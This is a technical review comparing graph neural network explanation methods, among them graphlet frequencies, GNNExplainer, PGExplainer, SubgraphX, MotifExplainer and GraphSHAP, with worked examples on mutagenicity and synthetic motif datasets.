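A path explains little to a chemist, and Lu and colleagues suspected that the paths indicated a six-node ring. They noticed a ring in an example molecule with a high frequency of four-node paths and none in an example with a low frequency. They also noted that a six-node ring contains six four-node paths, while a six-node chain contains three. This argument works for counts but not for frequencies, which are the same for a bare ring and a bare chain.

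In September 2024, Lu and colleagues switched to the 188 molecules of MUTAG and added the six-node ring to the list of patterns, which let them measure its frequency directly. The network reached 81.91% accuracy from structure alone, and the ring's frequency had a correlation of 0.6839 with its output. This is much stronger evidence than the paths provided, but someone had to suggest the ring first. The two correlations aren't directly comparable because the datasets and the selected molecules differ.

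GNNExplainer also picked out a carbon ring, along with the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, all of which are known to be mutagenic. But Ying and colleagues used the collection of 4,337 molecules and gave their network the atom types. Lu and colleagues compare only the ring, because recognising NH₂ and NO₂ requires atom types.

In the larger collection, hydrogen atoms are nodes too, so NH₂ has the same shape as NO₂. Neither a graphlet nor a network that receives no atom types can distinguish the two groups. Both methods identify the ring, but only one of the networks could use the fact that the ring was made of carbon.

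### Why more rings can mean a lower ring frequency

Molecules with more fused rings (rings that share an edge) have a lower ring frequency. A low ring frequency can therefore be associated with the mutagenic class, even though chemists link the ring itself to mutagenicity.

This happens because adding a ring adds one to the numerator of the ring's frequency and far more than one to the denominator, which counts every connected set of six nodes. A six-node ring on its own has only one such set, the whole ring, so the ring's frequency is 1. Two rings that share an edge have ten nodes and 35 connected sets of six. Only two of those sets are rings, so the frequency is 2/35. The other 33 combine nodes from both rings.

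Real molecules have other atoms attached, which also add to the denominator. The table shows the calculation for three molecules with one, two and three rings in a row and one nitro group each, leaving out hydrogen atoms.

| Molecule | Atoms | Six-node rings | Connected six-node subgraphs | Ring frequency | Rings per atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrobenzene | 9 | 1 | 17 | 0.059 | 0.11 |
| 1-Nitronaphthalene | 13 | 2 | 70 | 0.029 | 0.15 |
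| 9-Nitroanthracene | 17 | 3 | 136 | 0.022 | 0.18 |

From the first molecule to the last, the number of rings triples while the ring frequency falls by more than half. Lu and colleagues showed the same effect without the complications of real chemistry in a synthetic dataset of ring graphs, where the ring's relative frequency falls as the number of fused rings rises.

The last column of the table shows the opposite trend because it divides the number of rings by the number of atoms instead. Both columns correct for size in a reasonable way, but a user who saw only the sign of a correlation would draw opposite conclusions from them. Users also need to look at the molecules to interpret a ring frequency.

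The 2024 network may have recognised fused rings from each atom's number of neighbours (its degree), without tracing any ring. An atom shared by two rings has three neighbours within them, while most other ring atoms have two. The network received these degrees as input, so pairs of neighbouring atoms with degree 3 could have helped it to identify fused rings. The ring's frequency would still correlate with the output.

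### Adding houses lowers the house frequency

Lu and colleagues had run into the same problem in June 2024 with a synthetic dataset called BA-House. They generated 300 random base graphs of 10 to 40 nodes with the Barabási–Albert model and attached between 2 and 10 houses to half of them. The network had to distinguish graphs with attached houses from those without. The researchers expected the house to be the most important graphlet and to indicate that a graph had attached houses.

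Contrary to both expectations, the top-ranked graphlet was the five-node path, and graphs with a higher house frequency were more likely to be classified as having no attached houses.

Lu and colleagues calculated that attaching the houses lowered the average house frequency from 0.1313 to 0.0686, for two reasons. First, unlike the sparse base graphs in BA-2Motifs, these base graphs had many edges and already contained houses. Second, each attached house added only one house to the count, while the edge connecting it to the base created many new five-node subgraphs that lay partly in the house and partly in the base. The connecting edges also produced more five-node paths, which are rare in a densely connected base graph, and this probably explains the top-ranked graphlet.

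They argue that the reversal reflects something real about the network, because message passing also mixes information across the connecting edge. A node in an attached house receives messages from the base graph, which might make it harder for the network to recognise the complete house. This is plausible, but it is an analogy between two procedures, and the correlation would look the same if the network were only responding to a graph's density. The experiment does establish that planting a pattern in a dataset doesn't guarantee that the pattern's frequency will go up.

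### Triangle or house in BA-2Motifs

BA-2Motifs mostly avoids this problem because its base graphs are sparse. In September 2024, the network classified every graph correctly. The triangle's frequency had a correlation of 0.7887 with the network's output, and graphlets containing a triangle ranked above the complete house. Lu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the network uses the triangle rather than the whole house.

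The correlations don't show that the network detects only the triangle, though it might well do so, since a triangle is enough to tell a house from a 5-cycle. Every house graph contains one house and, almost certainly, one triangle, while the 5-cycle graphs contain neither, so both patterns separate the classes perfectly. Their frequencies vary among the house graphs only because the denominator, the number of connected subgraphs, varies.

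It's possible to work out how large the correlation should be. Suppose that the calculation covers all 1,000 graphs, and that no two graphs have the same probability. Let $r$ be the rank correlation between a pattern's frequency and the network's output among the 500 house graphs alone. For any pattern that is present in all the house graphs and absent from all the others, Spearman's correlation over the whole dataset is then approximately

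$$\rho \approx 0.80 + 0.13\,r$$

If triangle frequency is unrelated to the output among the house graphs, $r$ is zero and the overall correlation is about 0.80. The observed correlation of 0.7887 corresponds to an $r$ of about −0.1. So nearly all of the triangle's correlation comes from the fact that only one class has triangles, which is equally true of houses.

The correlations for the house and the triangle must both lie between about 0.67 and 0.94. Which one ranks higher depends on how the output varies among the house graphs with the number of connected three-node and five-node subgraphs. Those numbers mostly reflect how many neighbours the hubs in the random base have. Separating the two explanations would require a test on graphs that contain a triangle but no house.

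MotifExplainer, by contrast, returned the complete house and 5-cycle. Lu and colleagues object that it doesn't measure the importance of the smaller shapes inside them, such as the triangle and square in the house. This is a good objection, and the problem comes from how the method extracts motifs. For graphs outside chemistry, it extracts all cycles, merges any that share more than two nodes, and treats each remaining edge as a separate motif.

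The house has three cycles: the triangle, the square and the five-node cycle around the outside. The outer cycle shares three nodes with the triangle and four with the square, so the rule merges all three into one motif. MotifExplainer can then select the whole house or single edges elsewhere in the graph, but not the triangle alone. It would return the house even if the network relied only on the triangle. Neither method's result on this dataset shows whether the network uses the whole house or only the triangle.

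### Wheels and noise

The 2025 version also covers Shape, a synthetic dataset whose classes are named after the shapes of their graphs. One class is Wheel, named after a ring of nodes with a hub connected to every node on the ring. The explanation for this class included noise from the graphs.

A wheel shows how this can happen. With more than five nodes on the rim, at most six of the 21 five-node graphlets can occur in a clean wheel. One is a path along the rim. The other five consist of the hub and four rim nodes, and differ in which rim nodes are next to each other. Any other five-node graphlet must come from noise.

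Even one stray edge affects many subgraphs. A wheel with ten rim nodes has 210 subgraphs made up of the hub and four rim nodes. An extra edge between two rim nodes that aren't neighbours changes the shape of 28 of them, or 13%. Because GNNAnatomy calculates the frequencies from the original graphs, the surrogate's training data includes all of these altered shapes. The network may have learned from the noise too, and then an explanation that includes it would be accurate. Otherwise, that part of the explanation would describe the dataset more than the network.

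Lu and colleagues compare their 2025 results with those of XGNN and GNNInterpreter, two model-level explainers that construct a graph that the network assigns to a given class with high confidence. They object that the graph with the highest confidence may leave out patterns that the network has learned only partially, and that one graph can't represent a class whose members have different structures.

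Constructing a graph does have an advantage for wheels, because it can produce a hub with a complete rim of any length and no stray edges. The largest wheel that fits in a five-node graphlet has four nodes on its rim, so GNNAnatomy can return only a fragment of any larger wheel, and the user has to recognise the wheel from that fragment.

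## The case for subgraphs of the individual graph

Suppose a network classifies a candidate drug as mutagenic. A chemist who wants to fix the molecule has to know which atoms to change. An explanation that marks part of the molecule identifies specific atoms, while a list of 29 graphlet frequencies doesn't.

The network's prediction can also depend on location. A chain of 20 atoms with one extra atom attached to the fifth has the same 29 frequencies as the same chain with the extra atom attached to the tenth, because a five-node pattern that includes the extra atom extends at most three atoms along the chain from the branching point, and neither chain ends within that distance. But a message-passing network with three rounds can distinguish the two molecules. In the first, the third atom is two steps from both the end of the chain and the branching point, and no atom in the second is that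 close to both.

Ying and colleagues, who developed GNNExplainer, also argue that an explanation should cover node features, because the network uses them together with the structure. A reader can still recognise a marked nitrogen with two oxygens as a nitro group, whereas a graphlet keeps only the group's shape.

A marked subgraph is also a graph, so the network can classify it. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* describes the two usual tests. One deletes the subgraph and measures how much the output changes. The other keeps only the subgraph and measures how much of the output remains. GNNAnatomy runs its deletion test on a surrogate instead of the network.

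### GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer (2019) looks for the small subgraph that has the most information in common with the network's prediction. Let $Y$ be the prediction, $G_S$ a subgraph and $X_S$ the features of its nodes. The objective is the mutual information

$$\max_{G_S} \; MI(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two classes, it is 1 bit if the network gives each a probability of 0.5, and about 0.29 bits if the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. The first term, $H(Y)$, is fixed because the network is already trained, so maximising the mutual information means finding the subgraph for which the network's prediction is least uncertain.

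Taken literally, this objective would accept a subgraph for which the network assigns a high probability to the wrong class, since probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 have the same entropy as 0.95 and 0.05. In practice, Ying and colleagues replace the entropy with the negative logarithm of the probability of the class being explained, which is low only if the network still assigns that class a high probability.

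There are too many subgraphs to try them all. A graph with 26 edges has about 67 million subsets of edges. GNNExplainer instead gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1, which scales the messages that pass along it, and adjusts all the weights by gradient descent. With $A$ for the table of which nodes share an edge, $\omega_{ij} = \sigma(M_{ij})$ for the weight of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $\hat y$ for the class being explained, the usual implementation minimises

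$$-\log P\big(\hat y \mid A \odot \sigma(M), X\big) + \alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \omega_{ij} + \beta H(\Omega)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The $\alpha$ term penalises large explanations. The $\beta$ term penalises weights near 0.5, which pushes each edge either into or out of the explanation. A threshold then removes the edges with low weights.

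He, Mishne and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, worked out what this optimisation does in a simplified setting. The best weight for an edge is 1 if increasing its weight always raises the score of the predicted class, and 0 if increasing it always lowers the score. Without the penalties, the size of the effect doesn't matter, so an edge that adds 0.1 to the score gets the same weight as one that adds 2. The condition that an edge's effect never changes direction is strict, but they found that it often holds in practice.

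GNNExplainer's mask doesn't distinguish evidence against the prediction from irrelevant structure, which is a known weakness. Edges that count against the prediction end up at 0, and the size penalty pushes edges with no effect to 0 as well. A user can find the opposing edges by running GNNExplainer again with the other class as its target.

A second mask covers the node features, with one entry per feature that applies to every node in the subgraph. Setting an unwanted feature to zero wouldn't always work as a test. If a feature records whether an atom is nitrogen, it is already zero for a carbon atom, although the network may rely on that zero. GNNExplainer therefore replaces unselected features with values $Z$ drawn from the data:

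$$X = Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F$$

The original feature remains where the mask $F$ is 1, and the random value replaces it where $F$ is 0. On the collection of 4,337 molecules, GNNExplainer selected the features carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen. This is weak evidence about mutagenicity, since most organic molecules consist largely of those four elements.

The size limit is a problem too. Ying and colleagues set it to ten for both molecules and Reddit threads. *EiG-Search* gives a case in which no fixed size works. If a network classifies molecules only by whether they have a nitro group, the correct explanation is one nitro group for nitrobenzene and two for p-dinitrobenzene. Fixing the explanation's share of the molecule instead doesn't help, because that share also differs between the two.

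### PGExplainer

PGExplainer (2020) uses one small network to produce the masks for all graphs, instead of optimising a new mask for each one. *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, by Luo, Zhao and colleagues, describes the method at greater length.

To score an edge in a graph classifier, PGExplainer takes the vectors that the trained GNN computed for the two nodes and passes them through the small network. The output $\omega_{ij}$ can be any number, and it determines the probability that the edge belongs to the explanation. An output of 2, for example, means a probability of about 0.88. Training requires sampling edges according to these probabilities, but gradient descent can't adjust an all-or-nothing choice. PGExplainer therefore samples a weight that is usually close to 0 or 1:

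$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The smaller the temperature $\tau$, the closer the weights are to 0 or 1. The objective compares the GNN's output on each original graph $G^{(i)}$ with its output on $K$ sampled explanations of that graph, and adds up the differences over all the graphs in the training set:

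$$\min_\Psi \; -\sum_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_c P\big(c \mid G^{(i)}\big) \log P\big(c \mid \hat G_S^{(i,k)}\big)$$

The small network uses the same parameters $\Psi$ for every edge of every graph, so PGExplainer can explain a new graph without further training. In tests on molecules with about 25 atoms, GNNExplainer took 16.2 seconds per molecule. PGExplainer took 362 seconds to train and then 0.02 seconds per molecule, so it was faster overall for 23 or more molecules.

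PGExplainer has no feature mask. Luo and colleagues argue that other research has already covered how to explain features, and Lu and colleagues give the same reason for leaving features out of GNNAnatomy. But the edges PGExplainer marks still connect particular atoms, so its output contains chemical information that graphlet frequencies lack.

### An objective with trivial solutions

Researchers often describe GNNExplainer and PGExplainer as applications of the *graph information bottleneck*. On this principle, a good explanation $G'$ retains as little information as possible about the input graph $G$ while retaining as much as possible about its label $Y$:

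$$\min_{G'} \; I(G, G') + \alpha H(Y \mid G')$$

$I$ is mutual information, and the expected number of edges is also limited. Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024), in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, proved that this objective has trivial solutions. Their proof covers every task in which the label depends on the graph only through a function $h(G)$ that outputs a class label, including any task where the graph fully determines its class.

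The proof begins with the best explanations according to the objective. It then replaces each graph's explanation with that of a randomly chosen graph that has the same value of $h$. The new explanations are just as informative about the label, because the distribution of explanations within each class hasn't changed. They contain no more information about the input graph than the old ones, and usually less. The new set is therefore also optimal, although it gives no information about a graph beyond its class.

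On BA-2Motifs, the objective doesn't favour the correct explanation over an arbitrary code. Suppose that an explainer returns a single edge for every house graph and a path of two edges for every 5-cycle graph, and that only the shape of the explanation counts. The shape determines the class, so $H(Y \mid G')$ is zero. It contains 1 bit of information about the graph, the minimum needed to identify one of two equally common classes. Returning the complete house and the complete 5-cycle gives the same two values.

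Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by giving $G'$ to the trained network and comparing its prediction with the label. A single edge then does well only if the network classifies a single edge as a house. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer already make this kind of comparison, which their developers presented as a way to simplify the computation. The proof therefore applies more to the theory behind these programs than to the programs themselves.

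Huang and colleagues also proved a limitation that does apply to PGExplainer. Suppose either a nitro group or an amino group is enough to make a molecule mutagenic, and the explanation has room for only one of them. PGExplainer scores each edge using node vectors that depend only on the part of the molecule within a few steps of each node. It can't mark an amino group that occurs alone but leave out the same group when there is also a nitro group far away, because the amino group's edges get the same scores in both molecules. A chemist might well prefer to see both groups, but that counts as an error in the proof because it exceeds the size limit.

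K-FactExplainer combines several mask generators, using weights from another network that receives the whole graph. Its developers tested it on synthetic graphs in which each class had two possible motifs, and measured how much of a motif appeared among the top-ranked edges. The average was 0.43 with PGExplainer and 0.71 with K-FactExplainer using three generators.

### SubgraphX

Masks select edges individually, so the selected edges can be scattered across the graph. In *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) argue that people understand connected pieces more easily, and that a piece's importance isn't simply the sum of its edges' importance. Their method, SubgraphX, considers only connected subgraphs up to a maximum size and returns the highest-scoring one.

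SubgraphX searches by pruning. It starts with the whole graph and removes one node at a time, and if the graph falls apart, it continues with the largest piece. Once the remaining subgraph is small enough, SubgraphX scores it and starts again from the top. To choose which node to remove, it calculates for every candidate removal $a$

$$Q(a) + \lambda R(a) \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1 + C(a)}$$

and takes the highest. $Q(a)$ is the average score of the final subgraphs that the search has reached through this removal, $R(a)$ is the score of the subgraph immediately after it, and $C(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum runs over all candidate removals $b$ at this point. The second term favours removals that look promising but that the search has rarely tried. The method, known as Monte Carlo tree search, is also common in game-playing programs.

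Yuan and colleagues ran 20 such passes per graph and considered at most 12 removals at each step. That covers a tiny fraction of the possible subgraphs, and the result can depend on which ones the search visits. *ClusterNet*, a system that classifies microscopy data with a GNN, uses SubgraphX with 100 passes to make the results more stable.

The score is the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory. It divides what a group of players achieves together among its members, based on how much each adds when joining the others. In SubgraphX, the candidate subgraph is one player, every remaining node is another, and the achievement is the network's probability for the predicted class. If $P$ is the set of all players and $f(S)$ is the network's output when only the players in $S$ are present, the value of subgraph $G_i$ is

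$$\phi(G_i) = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{G_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\big(f(S \cup \{G_i\}) - f(S)\big)$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the players in $S$ come before $G_i$ if all players arrive in random order.

For example, suppose a molecule consists of a ring, a nitro group and a chain. The network's probability for the mutagenic class is 0.1 with none of them, 0.2 with the ring alone, 0.4 with the nitro group alone and 0.9 with both. The chain never changes the probability. The ring's Shapley value is then as follows.

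| Parts already present | Output without the ring | Output with the ring | The ring adds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1/3 |
| Nitro group | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1/6 |
| Chain | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| Nitro group and chain | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1/3 |

Multiplying each addition by its weight and summing gives 0.3 for the ring. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the nitro group and 0 for the chain. The values add up to 0.8, the difference between the network's output on the whole molecule and its output with nothing present.

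Simpler measures don't add up this way. Removing the ring from the whole molecule lowers the output by 0.5 and removing the nitro group lowers it by 0.7, for a total of 1.2. Adding each part to an empty molecule raises the output by only 0.1 and 0.3, for a total of 0.4. The two parts work mainly in combination, and the Shapley value splits the effect of the combination between them.

If the candidate subgraph contains both the ring and the nitro group, they count as a single player with a value of 0.8. But if the two are at opposite ends of the chain, a connected subgraph that contains both must also include the chain, which may put it over the size limit. Yuan and colleagues treat disconnected edges in the output of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer as a fault. Ying and colleagues point out that a graph classifier pools its node vectors, so an explanation of its output doesn't have to be connected.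 In this example, the correct explanation would be disconnected.

The exact calculation takes a lot of computation. With a five-node candidate in a 25-node graph, the 20 other players form more than a million combinations. SubgraphX therefore includes only players close enough to exchange messages with the candidate, and averages over 100 random combinations. This took 78 seconds per molecule in tests where GNNExplainer took 16. Calculating the values exactly for the same nearby players took more than ten hours.

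SubgraphX also keeps the absent nodes in the graph, with their features set to zero and their edges in place, because deleting them could change the network's output for unrelated reasons. From the second round of message passing on, an absent node can pass messages between its neighbours, so the output "without" a part may still depend on how that part connected the rest of the graph.

### Explanations for each layer

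These methods explain the network's final output. Work published in 2025 and 2026 also looks at how the output develops from one layer (round of message passing) to the next.

*SliceGX* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that labels product reviews as fraudulent or benign. The reviews are nodes, and edges connect reviews of the same product or by the same person. The network labels one fraudulent review as benign. To locate the error, SliceGX cuts the network off after a chosen layer and passes that layer's node vectors to the original final classifier. The shortened network labels the review correctly with one layer but incorrectly with two. The error therefore appears when the network adds information from reviews two steps away, most of which are benign.

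SliceGX then looks for a connected subgraph that explains the output at the chosen layer. It can do this only if the shortened network gives the same answer as the full one. The subgraph must also pass at least one of two tests, each using both networks. In the first, the subgraph alone must produce the answer, and in the second, removing its edges must change the answer.

SliceGX also separates the nodes that influence the output from those that only connect them to the node it is explaining. Earlier methods highlight both kinds in the same way. In the fraud example, the connecting review may only pass on information from a more influential review, which is the one an analyst would want to investigate.

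However, the final classifier was trained on vectors from the last layer and may misclassify vectors from an earlier one. SliceGX also assumes that every layer produces vectors of the same length. The GNNAnatomy network doesn't fit this design without changes, because its classifier takes the combined output of all four rounds.

A related approach keeps the whole network but gives each edge a separate weight in every layer, which can show, for example, that an edge matters in the first layer but not in the third. For networks without nonlinear functions, He, Mishne and colleagues proved that an edge's gradient in a layer equals the change in output from removing the edge in that layer alone, and that the contributions of all the edges in a layer add up to the network's score. Neither result holds exactly for the nonlinear networks that people use in practice.

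Other researchers train networks that output an explanatory subgraph along with each prediction, but these explanations may not be stable. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) finds that the scores four such networks give to the edges of BA-2Motifs graphs can differ between a first and a second pass.

### Fused rings and whole classes

Lu and colleagues object that an explanation of one graph can miss what distinguishes a class. They found that non-mutagenic molecules in MUTAG typically have a single ring, while mutagenic ones typically have several fused rings. For one ring count, the share of molecules with at most that many rings differs by 52 percentage points between the classes. GNNExplainer, applied to a different network and dataset, found rings and nitro groups but didn't show that fused rings were important.

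The size limit of ten may be part of the reason. Two fused six-atom rings have ten atoms and eleven bonds, so they fit only if the limit counts atoms, and even then they leave no room for a nitro group. A mask on such a molecule might well cover one ring and a few atoms of the other.

A larger limit would solve only part of the problem. A mask covers one molecule, so even a perfect mask can't show that mutagenic molecules tend to have more fused rings than harmless ones. The user would have to compare many masks to see this.

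Ying and colleagues anticipated this and proposed a way to combine explanations. For a class of nodes, they choose the node whose vector is closest to the class average, align the other nodes' explanations with that node's explanation, and take the median of the aligned edges as a prototype. They tried this with ten explanations from the same class and described alignment as the main difficulty, since explanations of the same class can differ a lot in structure. Finding the largest subgraph that several graphs share is also NP-hard.

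Luo and colleagues criticise this as an ad hoc post-processing step and present PGExplainer's shared parameters as the better solution. Sharing parameters means that the same rule produces every mask, but the rule is a neural network, so a user still can't read a pattern for the class from it. *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2026) instead builds the sharing into the classifier. It proposes a network that explains its decisions with counterfactuals, which are changes that would alter a prediction, and can reuse the same counterfactuals across graphs.

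One can also look for patterns that recur within the marked subgraphs, but this only works if one also checks the unmarked parts. For example, finding carbon rings in every explanation means little if they are just as common in the rest of each molecule.

Soós and colleagues (2025) use a genetic algorithm in which each candidate is a recurring pattern. All copies of the pattern in a graph together form the explanatory subgraph, so researchers can compare the pattern across graphs and see where it occurs in each one. Because the copies are part of the input graph, researchers can test them with the classifier itself.

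Their 2024 pilot on HIV molecules shows why the pattern needs to be found by searching. In one network, keeping only the copies of an arbitrarily chosen pattern changed the average prediction for active molecules by 0.033, while keeping only the rest of the molecule changed it by 0.008. The rest of the molecule preserved the prediction better than the pattern meant to explain it. The pilot couldn't reveal much about HIV activity, because all three networks gave active and inactive molecules almost the same average probability.

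In their 2025 study, Soós and colleagues replace the arbitrary choice with a genetic algorithm, because they don't fix the size of the pattern in advance and an exhaustive search would be impractical. They report that on two synthetic datasets their method found better explanatory subgraphs than existing methods did. However, they used only one pattern per explanation, and explaining a network that responds to a ring together with a nitro group would require two.

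## The case for motifs

Chemists have names for many of the structures they look for in a molecule, such as the nitro group and the benzene ring. A motif explanation uses units like these instead of 29 fixed shapes or an arbitrary piece of one graph. The search is also shorter, because a molecule contains far fewer such units than subgraphs.

It is difficult to decide which patterns count as units because "motif" has both a statistical and a chemical sense. GNN explainers mostly use the chemical sense, even when their developers describe motifs in statistical terms.

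### Patterns more common than chance

The statistical definition of a motif comes from Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*. They counted every three-node and four-node pattern in networks from biology and engineering, then compared the counts with those in randomised versions of each network, where every node keeps its number of incoming and outgoing edges. For four-node patterns, the randomised networks also contain as many copies of each three-node pattern as the real one, so that a larger pattern doesn't stand out merely because it contains a common smaller one.

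The *z-score* measures how unusual a count is. If pattern $g$ occurs $N_g$ times in the real network, and $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ are the mean and standard deviation of its count in the randomised networks, then

$$z_g = \frac{N_g - \mu_g}{\sigma_g}$$

One of their networks describes how 424 genes in the bacterium *E. coli* regulate each other. In a feed-forward loop, one gene regulates a second, and both regulate a third. The real network contains 40 of these loops, while the randomised ones contain 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. These rounded figures give a z-score of about 11, and the published value is 10. The feed-forward loop is less common than expected in food webs, so the same pattern can be a motif in one network and not in another.

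The result depends on which random graphs are used for comparison. The house's nodes have degrees 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, and there are seven ways to connect five numbered nodes so that each keeps its degree. Six of the resulting graphs are houses, with one triangle each. In the seventh, the two nodes of degree 3 both connect to the other three, and there are no triangles. The mean number of triangles is 6/7 and the standard deviation is 0.35, so the house's one triangle has a z-score of 0.41.

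Now suppose that the random graphs only need to have five nodes and six edges. There are 210 such graphs, with an average of 1.67 triangles and a standard deviation of 0.68, so the z-score becomes −0.98. The house has slightly more triangles than expected under the first model and fewer than expected under the second.

Larger networks have the same problem. In *Search for computational modules in the C. elegans brain*, Reigl, Alon and Chklovskii (2004) looked for patterns in a small worm's nervous system that occurred more often than the counts of smaller patterns would predict. They found some with two, three and four neurons, but none with five. A five-neuron pattern could still be very common, but its smaller parts would explain its frequency.

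In *Colored Motifs Reveal Computational Building Blocks in the C. elegans Brain*, Qian, Hintze and Adami (2011) used a different random model on the same worm. They labelled each neuron as a sensory neuron, a motor neuron or an interneuron (which connects other neurons), then kept the wiring fixed and shuffled the labels. The chain from a sensory neuron through an interneuron to a motor neuron was the most over-represented three-neuron pattern, although three-neuron chains had not been significant in earlier analyses without labels.

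This result makes biological sense, but the labels may not account for all of the difference, because the random model had also changed. The new model was also easy to reject, as the counts of all but one of the labelled three-neuron patterns differed significantly from those in the shuffled networks. After a correction for multiple testing, 40 of the 273 possible patterns were significantly over-represented.

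Researchers still compare networks with randomised versions in this way. *CeDNe* (2025), a software framework for modelling the worm's nervous system, does so for patterns of three neurons. But a high z-score doesn't show that a pattern has a function, since it can also result from how the network grew, as IEEE's *Network motifs* points out. Milo and colleagues also acknowledge that their test can miss patterns that are functionally important but not unusually common.

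A more basic limitation for explaining a classifier is that the z-score describes only the data. A pattern that is equally over-represented in both classes may have no effect on the predictions. The test can be used to find candidate patterns, but another method is needed to connect them to the network's output.

### Units that experts already name

A benzene ring on its own would fail the statistical test. There are 70 ways to connect six numbered nodes so that each has two neighbours. Sixty of them form a six-node ring and ten form two separate triangles, so the ring's z-score is 0.41, the same as for the triangle in the house. Chemists still treat the ring as a unit because they know how it behaves.

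Programs that extract motifs from molecules build in some of this knowledge. RECAP and BRICS, for example, cut a molecule at the types of bond they list as breakable and keep the fragments. Other programs keep simple rings and bonded pairs of atoms, or write the molecule as a line of text and look for recurring strings.

In fragment-based drug discovery, chemists build candidate drugs from a library of small fragments relevant to the property they want. *MotifExplainer* argues that chemists could add explanations made of such fragments directly to the library. If an explainer instead marked one and a half rings and a stray atom, the chemist would have to work out which fragment it had found.

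### MotifExplainer

*MotifExplainer* (2022) describes motifs as recurrent and statistically significant patterns, but its general extraction rule looks for cycles and leftover edges without testing for significance. For molecules, one can use RECAP or BRICS instead.

The method then passes each motif through the trained GNN as if it were a whole graph. This gives a vector $m_j$ for each motif, alongside the vector $h$ for the complete graph. An *attention* layer, which learns how much weight to give each item in a list, combines the motif vectors into a substitute for $h$:

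$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(m_j^\top W h)}{\sum_k \exp(m_k^\top W h)}, \qquad h' = \sum_j \alpha_j m_j$$

Training adjusts the table of weights $W$ so that the GNN's classifier gives nearly the same prediction for $h'$ as for $h$. The weights $\alpha_j$ are positive and add up to 1. The explanation consists of the motifs with a weight above $\sigma/t$, where $t$ is the number of motifs, so the user doesn't have to choose its size in advance. Setting $\sigma$ to 1 keeps every motif with an above-average weight.

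The table shows results on the 4,337 molecules and on BA-2Motifs. For the molecules, the figure is the average drop in the probability of the correct class when the GNN received only the edges the explainer kept, which were about 30% of the total. For BA-2Motifs, the figure is the explainer's accuracy in separating the edges of the house or 5-cycle from the rest.

| Explainer | Molecules: drop in probability | BA-2Motifs: accuracy |
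|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.260 | 0.742 |
| PGExplainer | 0.241 | 0.926 |
| SubgraphX | 0.287 | 0.774 |
| Same attention layer, applied to edges | 0.166 | 0.934 |
| MotifExplainer | 0.031 | 1.000 |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison, because those methods differ mainly in whether they use attention to choose edges or motifs. On the molecules, using motifs reduced the drop from 0.166 to 0.031. Part of the gain may come from keeping rings whole, since a complete ring looks more like the GNN's training data than a few scattered bonds do.

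The perfect score on BA-2Motifs is less impressive. The random base has practically no cycles, so the extraction rule produces about 21 candidates per graph: the complete house or 5-cycle, and 20 single edges. The explainer only has to pick the one candidate that isn't a single edge.

The attention weights also don't show which class a motif favours. A positive weight means only that the motif helps to reproduce the prediction. If the GNN gives a molecule a 0.6 probability of being mutagenic, the best combination may well include motifs that favour the non-mutagenic class. Lu and colleagues object that the method turns motifs into vectors that nobody can interpret. This is true of the calculation, but the output is still a set of marked motifs that a chemist can read.

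On the molecules, the MotifExplainer method marked NO₂ and NH₂ groups. *MotifExplainer* treats these groups as the correct answer because carbon rings occur in both classes. Neither group was in the extraction rules. The method could still find them by selecting their individual bonds because the GNN received each atom's type.

### GraphSHAP and the autism data

MotifExplainer needs access to the GNN's internal vectors. *Explaining Identity-aware Graph Classifiers through the Language of Motifs* (Perotti, Bajardi and colleagues, 2022) introduced GraphSHAP, which only needs to submit graphs to the classifier and read its outputs. GraphSHAP works on graphs whose nodes have fixed identities. In a set of brain networks, for example, node 17 is the same brain region in every person. A motif is then a particular set of edges between particular regions, and a researcher can propose motifs or extract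 them from data.

GraphSHAP gives each motif a Shapley value, as SubgraphX does for a candidate subgraph. In GraphSHAP, every player is a motif, and removing a player means masking that motif in the graph. A positive score means that masking the motif tends to lower the probability of class 1.

There are two ways to mask a motif. *Remove* deletes its edges. *Toggle* deletes the edges that are present and adds those that are missing, so it can also measure the effect of a motif's absence, which a mask over existing edges can't do. But toggling is hard to interpret if a motif is partly present. For example, if four of its ten edges are in the graph, toggling deletes those four and adds the other six, so the graph contains part of the motif both before and after.

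The exact calculation requires 1,024 masked graphs for 10 motifs and about $10^{30}$ for 100. Perotti and colleagues therefore use a shortcut with only two comparisons per motif. One masks the motif alone, and the other masks it when all the others are already masked. In the earlier example with a ring and a nitro group, masking the ring changed the output by 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The average, 0.3, is exactly the ring's Shapley value. The shortcut can be inaccurate when three or more motifs interact, but in tests with eight planted motifs, the correlation between its scores and the exact ones was above 0.95.

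Perotti and colleagues first tested GraphSHAP on 500 synthetic graphs with 100 nodes each. They planted six motifs of ten edges, each with a different probability of being added in one class and removed in the other. The strongest motif followed the class 75% of the time, and the weakest was a random control. The classifier reached 79% accuracy. The magnitude of the average score rose from 0.0009 for the control to 0.0263 for the strongest motif. With toggling, individual scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the scores expected from the planting procedure.

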